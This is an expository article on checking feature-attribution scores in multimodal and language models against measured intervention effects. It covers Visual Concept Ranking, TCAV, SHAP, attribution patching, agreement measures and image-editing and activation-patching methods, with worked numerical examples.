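# Validating feature-attribution scores in multimodal models against the effects of interventions

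## What it means to check an attribution score against an intervention

An attribution score estimates how much a feature contributes to a model's output. Researchers use these scores to find out what a neural network relies on, such as whether a system that reads chest X-rays responds to the lungs or to a label in the corner of the film. The estimates can be wrong, so researchers check them by changing each feature, measuring how much the output changes, and seeing whether features with high scores produce large changes.

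Large multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one family, OpenFlamingo, which accepts images and text in any order and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a photograph of a skin lesion and an unfinished sentence about it, the model assigns one probability to "benign" and another to "malignant". Attribution scores are meant to explain these probabilities. Related models in robotics take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

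A feature is anything that receives a score. It can be an image region, a token, a named visual concept such as "striped", or a component inside the network. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the features. They distinguish this from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature.

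Altering a model's input is an intervention, and the resulting change in output is the interventional effect. Suppose a model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.40 for a picture of skin, and 0.55 after somebody draws purple ink dots on the picture. The effect of the dots on the prediction for that picture is +0.15. Erasing the dots would change the model's prediction but not the patient's skin.

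### Why a score needs checking

When technicians take a chest X-ray, they often place a small metal token, called a laterality marker, at the edge of the field to show which side of the body is which. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who studied image-only networks in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, noticed that these markers differ between hospitals, as do pneumonia rates. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections together, meaning that a random patient with pneumonia ranked above a random patient without it about 86% of the time, with ties counting as half. A marker that identifies the hospital therefore helps predict who has pneumonia, although it has nothing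 to do with lungs.

Janizek and colleagues imagine a well-trained model that looks at opacities, which are cloudy patches in the lungs, and ignores the marker. An auditor tests it on X-rays from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia usually occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 X-rays show pneumonia, and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1. The marker appears on 45 of the 50 pneumonia images and 5 of the 50 healthy ones. The average output is then 0.82 for images with the marker and 0.18 for images without it, and the correlation between marker and output is 0.8. An auditor who used that correlation as a score would put the marker near the top of the list, even though adding or erasing the marker would not change the output.

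Other models do use the marker. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained image-only networks to detect COVID-19 and computed saliency maps, which give every pixel a score. The maps often highlighted laterality markers. They then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, about a millionfold increase in the odds. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more.

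The correlation between marker and output could be identical in the imagined model and in the real one. Only the intervention tells them apart.

Scores can also be too low. Sarpong and Commey give a one-feature model with output f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly its whole range. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of about 0.034. A score equal to the slope at that point would make the model's only feature look almost irrelevant.

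### The three parts of a validation

A validation needs a score and a measured effect for each feature, and a measure of how well the two agree. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, provide all three in an audit of eight navigation models. These models receive camera images and a route instruction that mentions landmarks, such as a black chair, and choose where to move.

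The researchers calculated the score by taking the share of attribution that fell on the landmark and subtracting the average share that fell on the same outline moved elsewhere in the image. To measure the effect, they painted over the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the frame and recorded how far the model's chosen movement shifted. They then painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and subtracted the shift it caused, so that a general reaction to damage would not count as a response to the landmark. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between score and effect across images. Each row of their data is one image with one landmark, whereas other studies have one row per feature.

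The scores agreed poorly with the measured effects. Across 23 combinations of model, output type and choice of current or past frames, the correlations ranged from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047. These correlations depend on the quality of both the scores and the effect measurements, so they don't show that the scores alone are at fault. Painting over a chair can leave its outline visible, and the control patch may also matter to the route. The evidence supported a larger average response to the landmark than to the control in only 6 of the 23 combinations. If most of the variation in the measured effects is noise, even a perfect score will correlate weakly with them.

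### Four measures of agreement

Researchers mostly use four measures of agreement, which can differ widely on the same data. The table below describes an invented model that reads chest X-rays. The scores are in arbitrary units, and each effect is the change in the predicted probability of pneumonia, in percentage points, when the feature is present instead of absent.

| Feature | Score | Effect | Rank by score | Rank by effect | Same sign? |
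|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | +20 | +30 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Laterality marker | +5 | −1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Pacemaker wire | +3 | −4 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Bright image | −1 | +3 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Tilted patient | −2 | +2 | 5 | 3 | No |

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With s for a score, e for an effect, and bars for averages, it is

r = Σ(s − s̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

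Pearson correlation runs from −1 (a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a rising line), and it does not depend on the units. Here the averages are 5 and 6, the numerator is 426, and the two sums in the denominator are 314 and 750, so r = 0.88. Lung opacity alone contributes 360 of the 426. Pearson correlation suits a reader who wants to know whether a larger score means a proportionately larger effect, but one extreme feature can determine the result.

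**Spearman rank correlation** replaces every value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. *VTK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, uses it to compare two attribution methods. If there are no ties, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. In the table, d is 0 for lung opacity and ±2 for each of the others, so the squares add up to 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.20. Spearman correlation is useful for checking whether the score puts features in the right order, but it gives lung opacity no extra weight for being far ahead of the rest.

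**Sign agreement** is the share of features whose score and effect have the same sign. Here it is 1 in 5, since only lung opacity's score gives the right direction. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction needs this number. It is less reliable when effects are close to zero, because the marker's −1 could easily become +1 with another set of test images.

**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are also among the k features with the largest effects, ignoring signs. For k = 2, the highest-scoring features are lung opacity and the marker, while those with the largest effects are lung opacity and the pacemaker wire, so the overlap is 1 in 2. The measure suits an auditor who has time to investigate only a few features. However, chance alone can produce a high overlap when the table is small. Two features drawn at random from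 five would overlap with the true top two by 40% on average.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and then formally defined several such measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the interviewees, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they use, and 24 considered the raw values from different attribution methods not directly comparable. The study compared explanations with one another, but the arithmetic is the same when one column holds measured effects. Its definition of sign agreement is stricter than the one above because it counts only features that appear in both top-k lists and divides by k. On the table, with k = 2, that gives 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 5. Readers therefore need to know which features were counted before they can interpret a paper's "sign agreement".

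### Conditions, seeds and replicates

Five rows are too few to distinguish a good score from one that looks good by chance, so researchers repeat the experiment in two ways, each for a different purpose.

A condition is one setting of the experiment. To test their scoring method, Visual Concept Ranking, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further, on synthetic pictures. They set the correlation between a feature, such as the colour red, and the label "positive" to one of five values from −1 to +1, so that the models would differ in how much they rely on red. If red had the same effect in every model, the effect column for red would be constant and its scores would have nothing to correlate with.

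A replicate repeats the same condition with different random choices. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model meets the images, and a seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so fixes those choices. Researchers can also resample the data. Janizek and colleagues made ten bootstrap replicates of each condition, drawing from the 400 training images with replacement, so that some images appeared more than once and others not at all. The test images stayed the same. (The paper also refers to the ten repeats as "seeds".)

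Replicates show how much a result varies by chance, which a single run cannot show. Sarpong and Commey therefore include seeds and variance estimates in their checklist of what an attribution study should report. But replicates don't add new features. A researcher who trains a model ten times on red and green shapes can learn a lot about those two colors, but still won't know whether the score also works for stripes.

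### Two questions for any correlation

The correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects depends on which comparisons are included. In the invented table, the Pearson correlation is 0.88 across all five features, but leaving lung opacity out of the calculation changes it to −0.77. Among the remaining four, features with higher scores tend to have lower effects.

Published results show milder versions of this. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), a study of language-only models, reports a lower correlation between scores and the effects of edits when the sample includes every token. The suspected reason is that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise dominates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient-based estimates for a robot model, π0.5, with the measured effects of replacing its internal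 activations. Excluding the directional type of altered instruction raised the Spearman correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant by conventional standards, and raised the Pearson correlation only from 0.089 to 0.097. A sample can also mix comparisons between features with comparisons between training conditions, and calculating a single correlation across both can change the size or even the sign of the result.

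Researchers usually report the correlation between scores and effects with a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated. The standard formula assumes that every row is an independent observation. For the five invented features, it gives a p-value of about 0.05. Copying the five rows ten times leaves the correlation at 0.88 but lowers the p-value to below 10⁻¹⁵, even though the copies add no information. Replicates of one condition tend to resemble one another, and to that extent they act like copies. The overall correlation that Janizek and colleagues report for Visual Concept Ranking is based on 800 data points from 16 features.

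## How a sensitivity score is computed over test inputs

Each of those 800 points pairs a measured effect with a sensitivity score. The score is computed from gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as its internal numbers change. Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) combines the gradients from a set of test images into one number per concept.

### From images to a score

An auditor starts with a list of words and a set of unlabelled images, usually a few hundred. For skin lesions, Janizek and colleagues used large word lists, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatological terms, to find associations nobody had thought to look for.

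A separate model, OpenCLIP, labels every image for every word. It has an image encoder φᵥ and a text encoder φₜ. Training placed images and their captions close together in one vector space, so the angle between two vectors indicates how well a word fits an image. The label for image i and concept k is the cosine of that angle:

Yᵢₖ = φᵥ(Iᵢ) · φₜ(Cₖ) / (‖φᵥ(Iᵢ)‖ ‖φₜ(Cₖ)‖)

A photograph of a zebra should get a higher label for "striped" than a photograph of a brown horse.

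The auditor then gives each image to the multimodal model with the same prompt and records the activation vector aᵢ at the prompt's last token. This vector has thousands of entries. Ridge regression finds weights that predict the concept's labels from the activations:

ŵₖ = the w that minimises Σᵢ (aᵢ · w − Yᵢₖ)² + λ‖w‖²

The weight vector has more entries than there are images, so many weight vectors would fit the labels equally well. The penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights small and leaves exactly one solution. Dividing that solution by its length gives the concept activation vector, vₖ = ŵₖ / ‖ŵₖ‖, the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest.

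Next comes the model's answer. For an answer of L tokens, such as "malignant", the task score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

Sᵢ = (1/L) Σₜ log P(token t | image i, prompt, earlier tokens)

The gradient ∇S(aᵢ) lists how fast this score changes as each entry of the activation changes. Its dot product with vₖ is the directional derivative, the slope of the score along the concept's direction. VCR's sensitivity score is the mean slope over all N images:

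ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

Because vₖ is the same for every image, ψₖ equals the dot product of vₖ with the average gradient. The same average gradient is used for every concept, so long word lists add little running time. Going from 500 to 20,000 concepts added 8 seconds to a run of roughly 60 to 90 seconds, whereas running time grew in proportion to the number of images.

For the 800 points, Janizek and colleagues took activations from the model's final transformer block and used the prompt "This image is" with the answer "positive".

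Before VCR, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, as part of a method called TCAV. They collected pictures of a concept, only 30 in some experiments, along with random pictures. They trained a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images, such as all zebras, for which the directional derivative along this vector is positive. They noted that one could instead use a metric that accounts for magnitude, and VCR does so by taking the mean. VCR also replaces the hand-picked examples with OpenCLIP's labels, and the class score with the log-probability of a text answer.

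### An example with three images

Suppose the activation has only two entries and the concept is "red". All the numbers below are invented.

| Image | Activation | Label for "red" | Gradient | Slope along "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.40 | (1, 2) | +2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.04 | (−3, 1) | −1.8 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.20 | (0.5, 0) | +0.4 |

The rows of the matrix A are the activations, and the column vector y contains the labels. The ridge solution is ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Here AᵀA has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Aᵀy = (0.64, 0.36). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.64/4 = 0.16 and 0.36/3 = 0.12. Dividing the vector (0.16, 0.12) by its length, 0.20, gives the concept activation vector (0.8, 0.6).

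For image 1, the slope is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.0. Moving its activation 0.1 units along the vector would raise the log-probability of "positive" by about 0.2, which multiplies the probability by about 1.22. The same slope can therefore produce different changes in probability. A probability of 0.50 would rise by about 11 percentage points, but one of 0.05 would rise by only about 1.

The mean of the three slopes is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The average gradient, (−0.5, 1), gives the same answer: −0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.2.

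### What averaging does

The score of 0.2 is small because the slopes of images 1 and 2 nearly cancel. A concept with a slope of 0.2 on all three images would get the same score, although the model's behaviour would be quite different.

The score is the model's average response to the test images, so it also depends on which images the auditor chose. Both images are valid inputs, but without image 1 the mean slope along the same vector would be −0.7, and without image 2 it would be +1.2.

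Changing the images changes the vector too. If the auditor removes image 1 and fits the regression again, the score changes from −0.7 to −1.07. In a real model with more activation entries than images, the ridge solution is a weighted sum of the images' activations, so it cannot point in a direction that none of them contains. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) cite earlier evidence in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that vectors learned from different image collections can point in quite different directions, even for the same concept.

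A mean does have an advantage over TCAV's share of positive slopes. If the slope of image 3 in the example changed from +0.4 to −0.1, the share would drop from 2/3 to 1/3, while the mean would fall only from 0.20 to 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N here is the number of random comparison pictures. The variance of the slopes falls in the same way, but that of the TCAV score may not, because a slope that should be zero can still come out positive or negative. They describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

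*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, the cumulative normal distribution Φ(α × slope), where α sets the steepness. With α = 1, the same slip in image 3 would lower the score from 0.56 to 0.49.

An auditor can stop opposite signs from cancelling by averaging the absolute slopes. In the example, this gives (2.0 + 1.8 + 0.4)/3 = 1.4, seven times the signed mean. Which number is better depends on the question. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *ϕ-Table* that a feature can be important without an overall direction. Their example is an output that contains the square of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero. If the feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the slopes of its square are −2, 0 and 2, so the signed mean is zero and the mean absolute slope is 1.33.

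The absolute value has its own drawbacks. It makes noise look important, since a concept whose slopes were pure noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1 would still have a mean absolute value of about 0.8. It also discards the direction, which is necessary for a validation like VCR's. Red raises the probability of "positive" in some of the fine-tuned models and lowers it in others, and an absolute score could not distinguish them. The score and the effect it is compared with should therefore be either both signed or both absolute.

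### SHAP scores in a language-only model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares averaged SHAP scores with the effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, a language-only model. SHAP switches features one at a time from background values to their actual values. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

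The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary, which in this case held 32,768 features. The researchers trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, one linear and one with a hidden layer. They selected 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

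The features were scored with SHAP and two gradient methods. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Gradient × Input uses only the gradient at the input. Each feature's global score is the average of its signed scores over 2,000 sentences. Each intervention either set a feature to zero or added a fixed amount to it, and its effect was measured as the shift in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

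On the nonlinear probe, the methods agreed moderately to strongly about which features mattered most. The rank correlation between absolute scores was 0.42 for SHAP and Gradient × Input, 0.62 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.80 for the two gradient methods. (On the linear probe the three methods are mathematically identical.)

The attribution methods agreed much less with the effects of the interventions than with one another. When the researchers added to a feature at the last token, the rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.28 for SHAP, 0.28 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Gradient × Input. Only the SHAP and Integrated Gradients correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For direction, the correlations were −0.16, −0.05 and −0.03, none significant.

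Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explain the probes, whereas the interventions test effects on GPT-2's choice of words. A feature that helps a probe classify a review need not affect the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the scores apply to the language model itself.

The averaging is a further problem. For the linear probe, the global SHAP score of feature j reduces to

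wⱼ × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random parts of one dataset, so the difference in brackets shrinks towards zero as the samples grow. With only 100 background sentences, what remains is largely chance, and chance can decide its sign. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes the same problem for conditional SHAP, a variant that respects the dependence between features: the average of the signed contributions is guaranteed to be close to zero.

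The probe's raw weights avoid this cancellation because a linear probe's weights are its gradients, which are the same for every sentence, so averaging doesn't change them. Their rank correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. VCR also averages gradients without multiplying them by a distance from a baseline, so SHAP's poor directional results are weaker evidence against VCR than they first appear.

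Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the global scores with local scores, which are SHAP scores for a single sentence. For each of 100 sentences, they combined the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, set each feature to zero in turn, and correlated both kinds of score with the effects of zeroing. They repeated the analysis using only the features that were active in the sentence. The table gives the average rank correlations.

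| Probe and comparison | Local, all features | Global, all features | Local, active only | Global, active only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, size | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear, direction | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear, size | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Nonlinear, direction | 0.102 | −0.239 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

When all features were included, local scores predicted the size of the effects far better than global scores did. Many features with large global scores are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Local scores reflect which features are active, which improves their predictions. Among active features alone, local scores had no advantage, and global scores did better on the nonlinear probe.

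Local scores kept their advantage in direction, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information, which fits the cancellation in the formula above. The strongly negative global correlations are harder to interpret because all 100 sentences share one set of global scores, so an unlucky set of signs would recur in every sentence.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they appended a clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, the local SHAP scores distinguished the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly.

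### Why a gradient can misjudge a large change

A gradient describes an infinitely small step, but an intervention usually changes a feature completely. Researchers have studied this gap most closely for activation patching, again in language-only models. Activation patching replaces an internal activation a with its value a + δ from another input and measures the change in an output M:

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

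This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation, as if the output were a straight line:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion, which adds successive corrections to the straight line:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The leading error of attribution patching is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the step and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For a smooth model, the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the step size, so it matters little when δ is small.

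Dividing the size of the leading error by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A value far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound. A value near 1 means that curvature could change its size drastically or reverse its sign. (A high "reliability score" thus indicates low reliability.)

The one-feature model from earlier, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), has a slope of 5 and a second derivative of −25 at x = 0. For a step to x = 0.1, the gradient estimate is 0.5 and the true change is 0.393. Adding the second-order term, −0.125, gives 0.375, which is much closer, and R̃ is 0.25. For a step to x = 1, the gradient estimate is 5 and the true change is 0.993. The second-order term is −12.5, so the corrected estimate is −7.5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true change than the uncorrected estimate. R̃ is 2.5 for this step, a clear warning that the estimate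 is unreliable.

To handle large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into K smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. In the example, five steps give 0.79 and ten give 0.95. They compute the second-order term with a Hessian-vector product, which needs one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full Hessian.

The correction was tested on 14 combinations of model and task. The error measure is the mean absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table gives five of the results as percentages. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct name out of two.

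| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

Five steps cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B on names by 82%. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, much as in the one-feature example. The correction helped little on the two factual-recall tasks in the table, where errors of about 49% and 57% remained even after five steps.

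The reliability score is a useful but imprecise filter. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

Most of the curvature came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that gradients approximate attention poorly when it is saturated, meaning that it already falls almost entirely on certain tokens. They also found that attribution patching missed components whose positive and negative effects cancelled.

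VCR's validation uses activations from the final transformer block, so little of the network lies between them and the answer. Even so, a log-probability cannot rise above zero, so its slope must flatten as it approaches that limit. If a model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.50, raising one answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 4 raises its probability to 0.98. Its log-probability rises by 0.67, whereas the initial slope predicts a rise of 2.0.

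VCR's formula also leaves out the size of the change. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the actual shift δ, but VCR multiplies it by a unit vector. Suppose turning a shape red moves the activation 10 units along the "red" vector, while adding stripes moves it only 2 units along the "striped" vector. If both concepts have a sensitivity of 0.1, the straight-line estimates of their effects are 1.0 and 0.2. A constant shift only rescales the scores when an auditor compares models on a single concept, but in a comparison across several concepts, different shifts weaken the match between scores and effects, even if every slope is exact. In their chest X-ray experiment, Janizek and colleagues weighted the slopes by a quantity calculated from each concept's variance, which might partly compensate, but the formula for ψₖ contains no such weight.

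Using more test inputs does not necessarily remove a gradient's error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching tends to misestimate a component in the same direction across prompts, so the error remains in the average. They measured the exact effects on a few prompts, then added each component's mean error to its average estimate on other prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on a factual-completion task. If gradients misestimate a visual concept's effect in the same direction on most images, using more images will make the VCR score more stable without making it more accurate.

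## How the effect of an intervention is measured

A test of an attribution score is only as reliable as the measurement of the effect it is compared with. Different ways of measuring the effect can give different results for the same feature and model. The table lists the main procedures. Unlike the others, fine-tuning produces models in which features have different effects, which researchers must then measure with one of the other procedures.

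| Procedure | What changes | What stays fixed | What researchers read out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing | Part of an image | The rest of the image, the prompt, the model | Change in output for that image |
| Balanced comparison | Which group of images the model receives | The prompt, the model, the mix of other features | Difference between the groups' average outputs |
| Ablation or steering | An internal component or direction | The image, the prompt, the weights | Change in output |
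| Activation patching | An activation, replaced with its value from another run | The rest of the input, the weights | Change in output, often as a difference between two logits |
| Fine-tuning | The training data and therefore the weights | The architecture, the test images | The feature's effect in each new model |

### Editing an image

To test whether ink marks raise predictions of skin cancer, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of skin without lesions. They drew four purple dots at random places on each picture and compared the average log-probability of "malignant" with and without the dots. Because this kind of edit compares each picture with an altered copy of itself, differences in lighting or skin tone between pictures cannot explain the result.

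The test of facial backgrounds was less tightly controlled. It compared plain patches of skin with patches placed on pictures of faces, so any other difference between the two sets, such as visible seams, could contribute to the measured effect.

Removing an object from a picture leaves a gap that must be filled. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used a generative model to remove three to six objects, one at a time, from each of 307 scenes. They asked 19 multimodal models for five descriptions of every picture and turned each description into a vector. They measured an object's effect as one minus the average cosine similarity between the descriptions with and without the object. This measure can rank the objects in a scene, but it has no sign, so it would be a poor match for a signed score. It is also above zero when nothing has changed,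 because a model's descriptions of the same picture vary.

The edits sometimes changed more than the object. In one scene, removing a television also removed the pink glow of an LED light from the wall. Wen and colleagues found that changes outside the edited region were only weakly related to the object's size (r = −0.166). Their main findings held when they repeated the experiment with a different inpainting model.

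*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) uses a control to separate the effect of the intended change from the effect of editing traces. The researchers cut an object out, filled in the background and pasted the same object back. The models did no better on these pictures than on unedited ones, so editing traces alone did not explain their scores on the benchmark. Researchers validating attribution scores could subtract the effect of such a sham edit from the effect of the real one.

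### Comparing balanced groups of images

Researchers can also leave the images alone and compare two groups:

effect of X = average P("positive") with X − average P("positive") without X

This difference was 0.64 for the imagined X-ray model on the hospital's images, because the laterality marker usually accompanied pneumonia. In a balanced set, pneumonia appears in half the images with the marker and half the images without it. The two averages are then equal and the measured effect is zero, which is correct because the model ignores the marker. Janizek and colleagues balanced two features in this way in their experiment on synthetic shapes, with 50 test images for each of the four combinations.

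Balance on one other feature is not always enough. Let u stand for everything in an image apart from the feature, and let f(u, 1) and f(u, 0) be the model's output with and without it. The average causal effect is

E[f(u, 1) − f(u, 0)]

where E is the average over all images. A comparison of groups measures

E[f(u, 1) | feature present] − E[f(u, 0) | feature absent]

These are equal if u has the same distribution in both groups. If the images with markers also came from a scanner that produces brighter pictures, the comparison would include the effect of brightness, even if the researcher had balanced pneumonia across the groups. Synthetic images largely avoid this problem, because a program can choose positions, sizes and backgrounds at random, independently of the feature. The balanced difference is then an unbiased estimate of the average causal effect for images of that kind. Researchers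 must still define "absent", because a shape that is not red must have some other colour, and the effect of red may depend on which colour that is.

Paired edits usually give more precise estimates than separate groups. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. The difference between two groups of 100 images then has a standard error of √(0.20²/100 + 0.20²/100) = 0.028. If a researcher instead edits 100 images and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across them, the standard error is 0.05/√100 = 0.005.

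### Fine-tuning a model to vary the effect

Janizek and colleagues varied the effects of their synthetic features by fine-tuning models on data with different feature-label correlations. They could not use the correlation as a measure of the effect, because a model may ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly if another feature predicts it equally well. They therefore measured the effect in every fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may also change how a model represents the feature, so they had to compute a new concept activation vector for each model.

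### Changing what happens inside the model

Ablation removes all or part of an internal component's contribution. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers looked for components that make multimodal models say "yes" when asked about an object that isn't in the picture. They multiplied the outputs of these components by a factor between 0 and 0.75. With the best setting for each of five models, the rate of these hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen components did not lower the rate in any of the three models on which they tried it, and in one it raised the rate by 7.2 points.

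Steering pushes activations along a direction. Liu and colleagues steered attention heads in InternVL3-8B along directions that distinguish correct from hallucinated answers. With 12 heads, strengths of 5, 10 and 15 all produced the same counts of right and wrong answers. With 96 heads and a strength of 20, the hallucination rate rose from 20% to 74%. The effect at one strength is therefore weak evidence of the effect at another, and counting right and wrong answers misses any change too small to flip an answer.

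The position of the intervention also matters. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) adds a direction at every token position because visual information is spread over hundreds of image tokens. VCR uses only the prompt's last token.

Adding a feature may also be harder than removing it. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) describes edits to only the visual tokens that cover an object. Subtracting the object's direction from these tokens often removed the object from the caption, but inserting an object required tokens that the language model would interpret as an object.

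Activation patching compares three runs. Liu and colleagues ran each model on the original image and question, ran it again with noise added to the visual tokens, and then repeated the noisy run with one component restored to its original value. They read out Δ, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one:

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

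If Δ is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, restoring the component recovers a quarter of the total effect. But the effects of separate components may not add up to their joint effect. When Liu and colleagues restored groups of components at once, the joint effect averaged only 0.32 times the sum of the individual effects, ignoring signs. The components apparently carried overlapping information.

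Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to bring back part of the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs the original. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports patching in both directions between two prompts about the same image, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. One prompt leads the model to answer from the image and the other from what it knows about strawberries. The effect is measured as the share of examples in which the top answer flips. Because the image never changes, this design introduces no unnatural images.

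### Blurring, noise, blank images and pasted objects

No method of removing information from a picture is neutral. Blurring removes detail but keeps the layout and much of the colour. Grey squares hide some regions completely and leave others intact. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) describes noise images in which each colour channel keeps the original picture's average and spread. These images contain no recognisable objects but may still carry some visual signal.

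Replacing an image with a blank one doesn't remove all visual evidence. If the question is whether the image contains a dog, a grey rectangle is good evidence that it doesn't. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared six ways of removing the image from Qwen3-VL-4B on 100 yes-or-no questions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far each method moved the model's answers from those it gave to the text alone. They also computed a bias score from Shapley values. This score is higher when the text pulls the answer towards the one the model would give without the image.

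| Replacement for the image | Divergence from text-only answers | Average bias score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | 0.37 | +0.181 |
| Average visual embedding | 1.38 | −0.154 |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 | +0.034 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.148 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | +0.138 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.030 |

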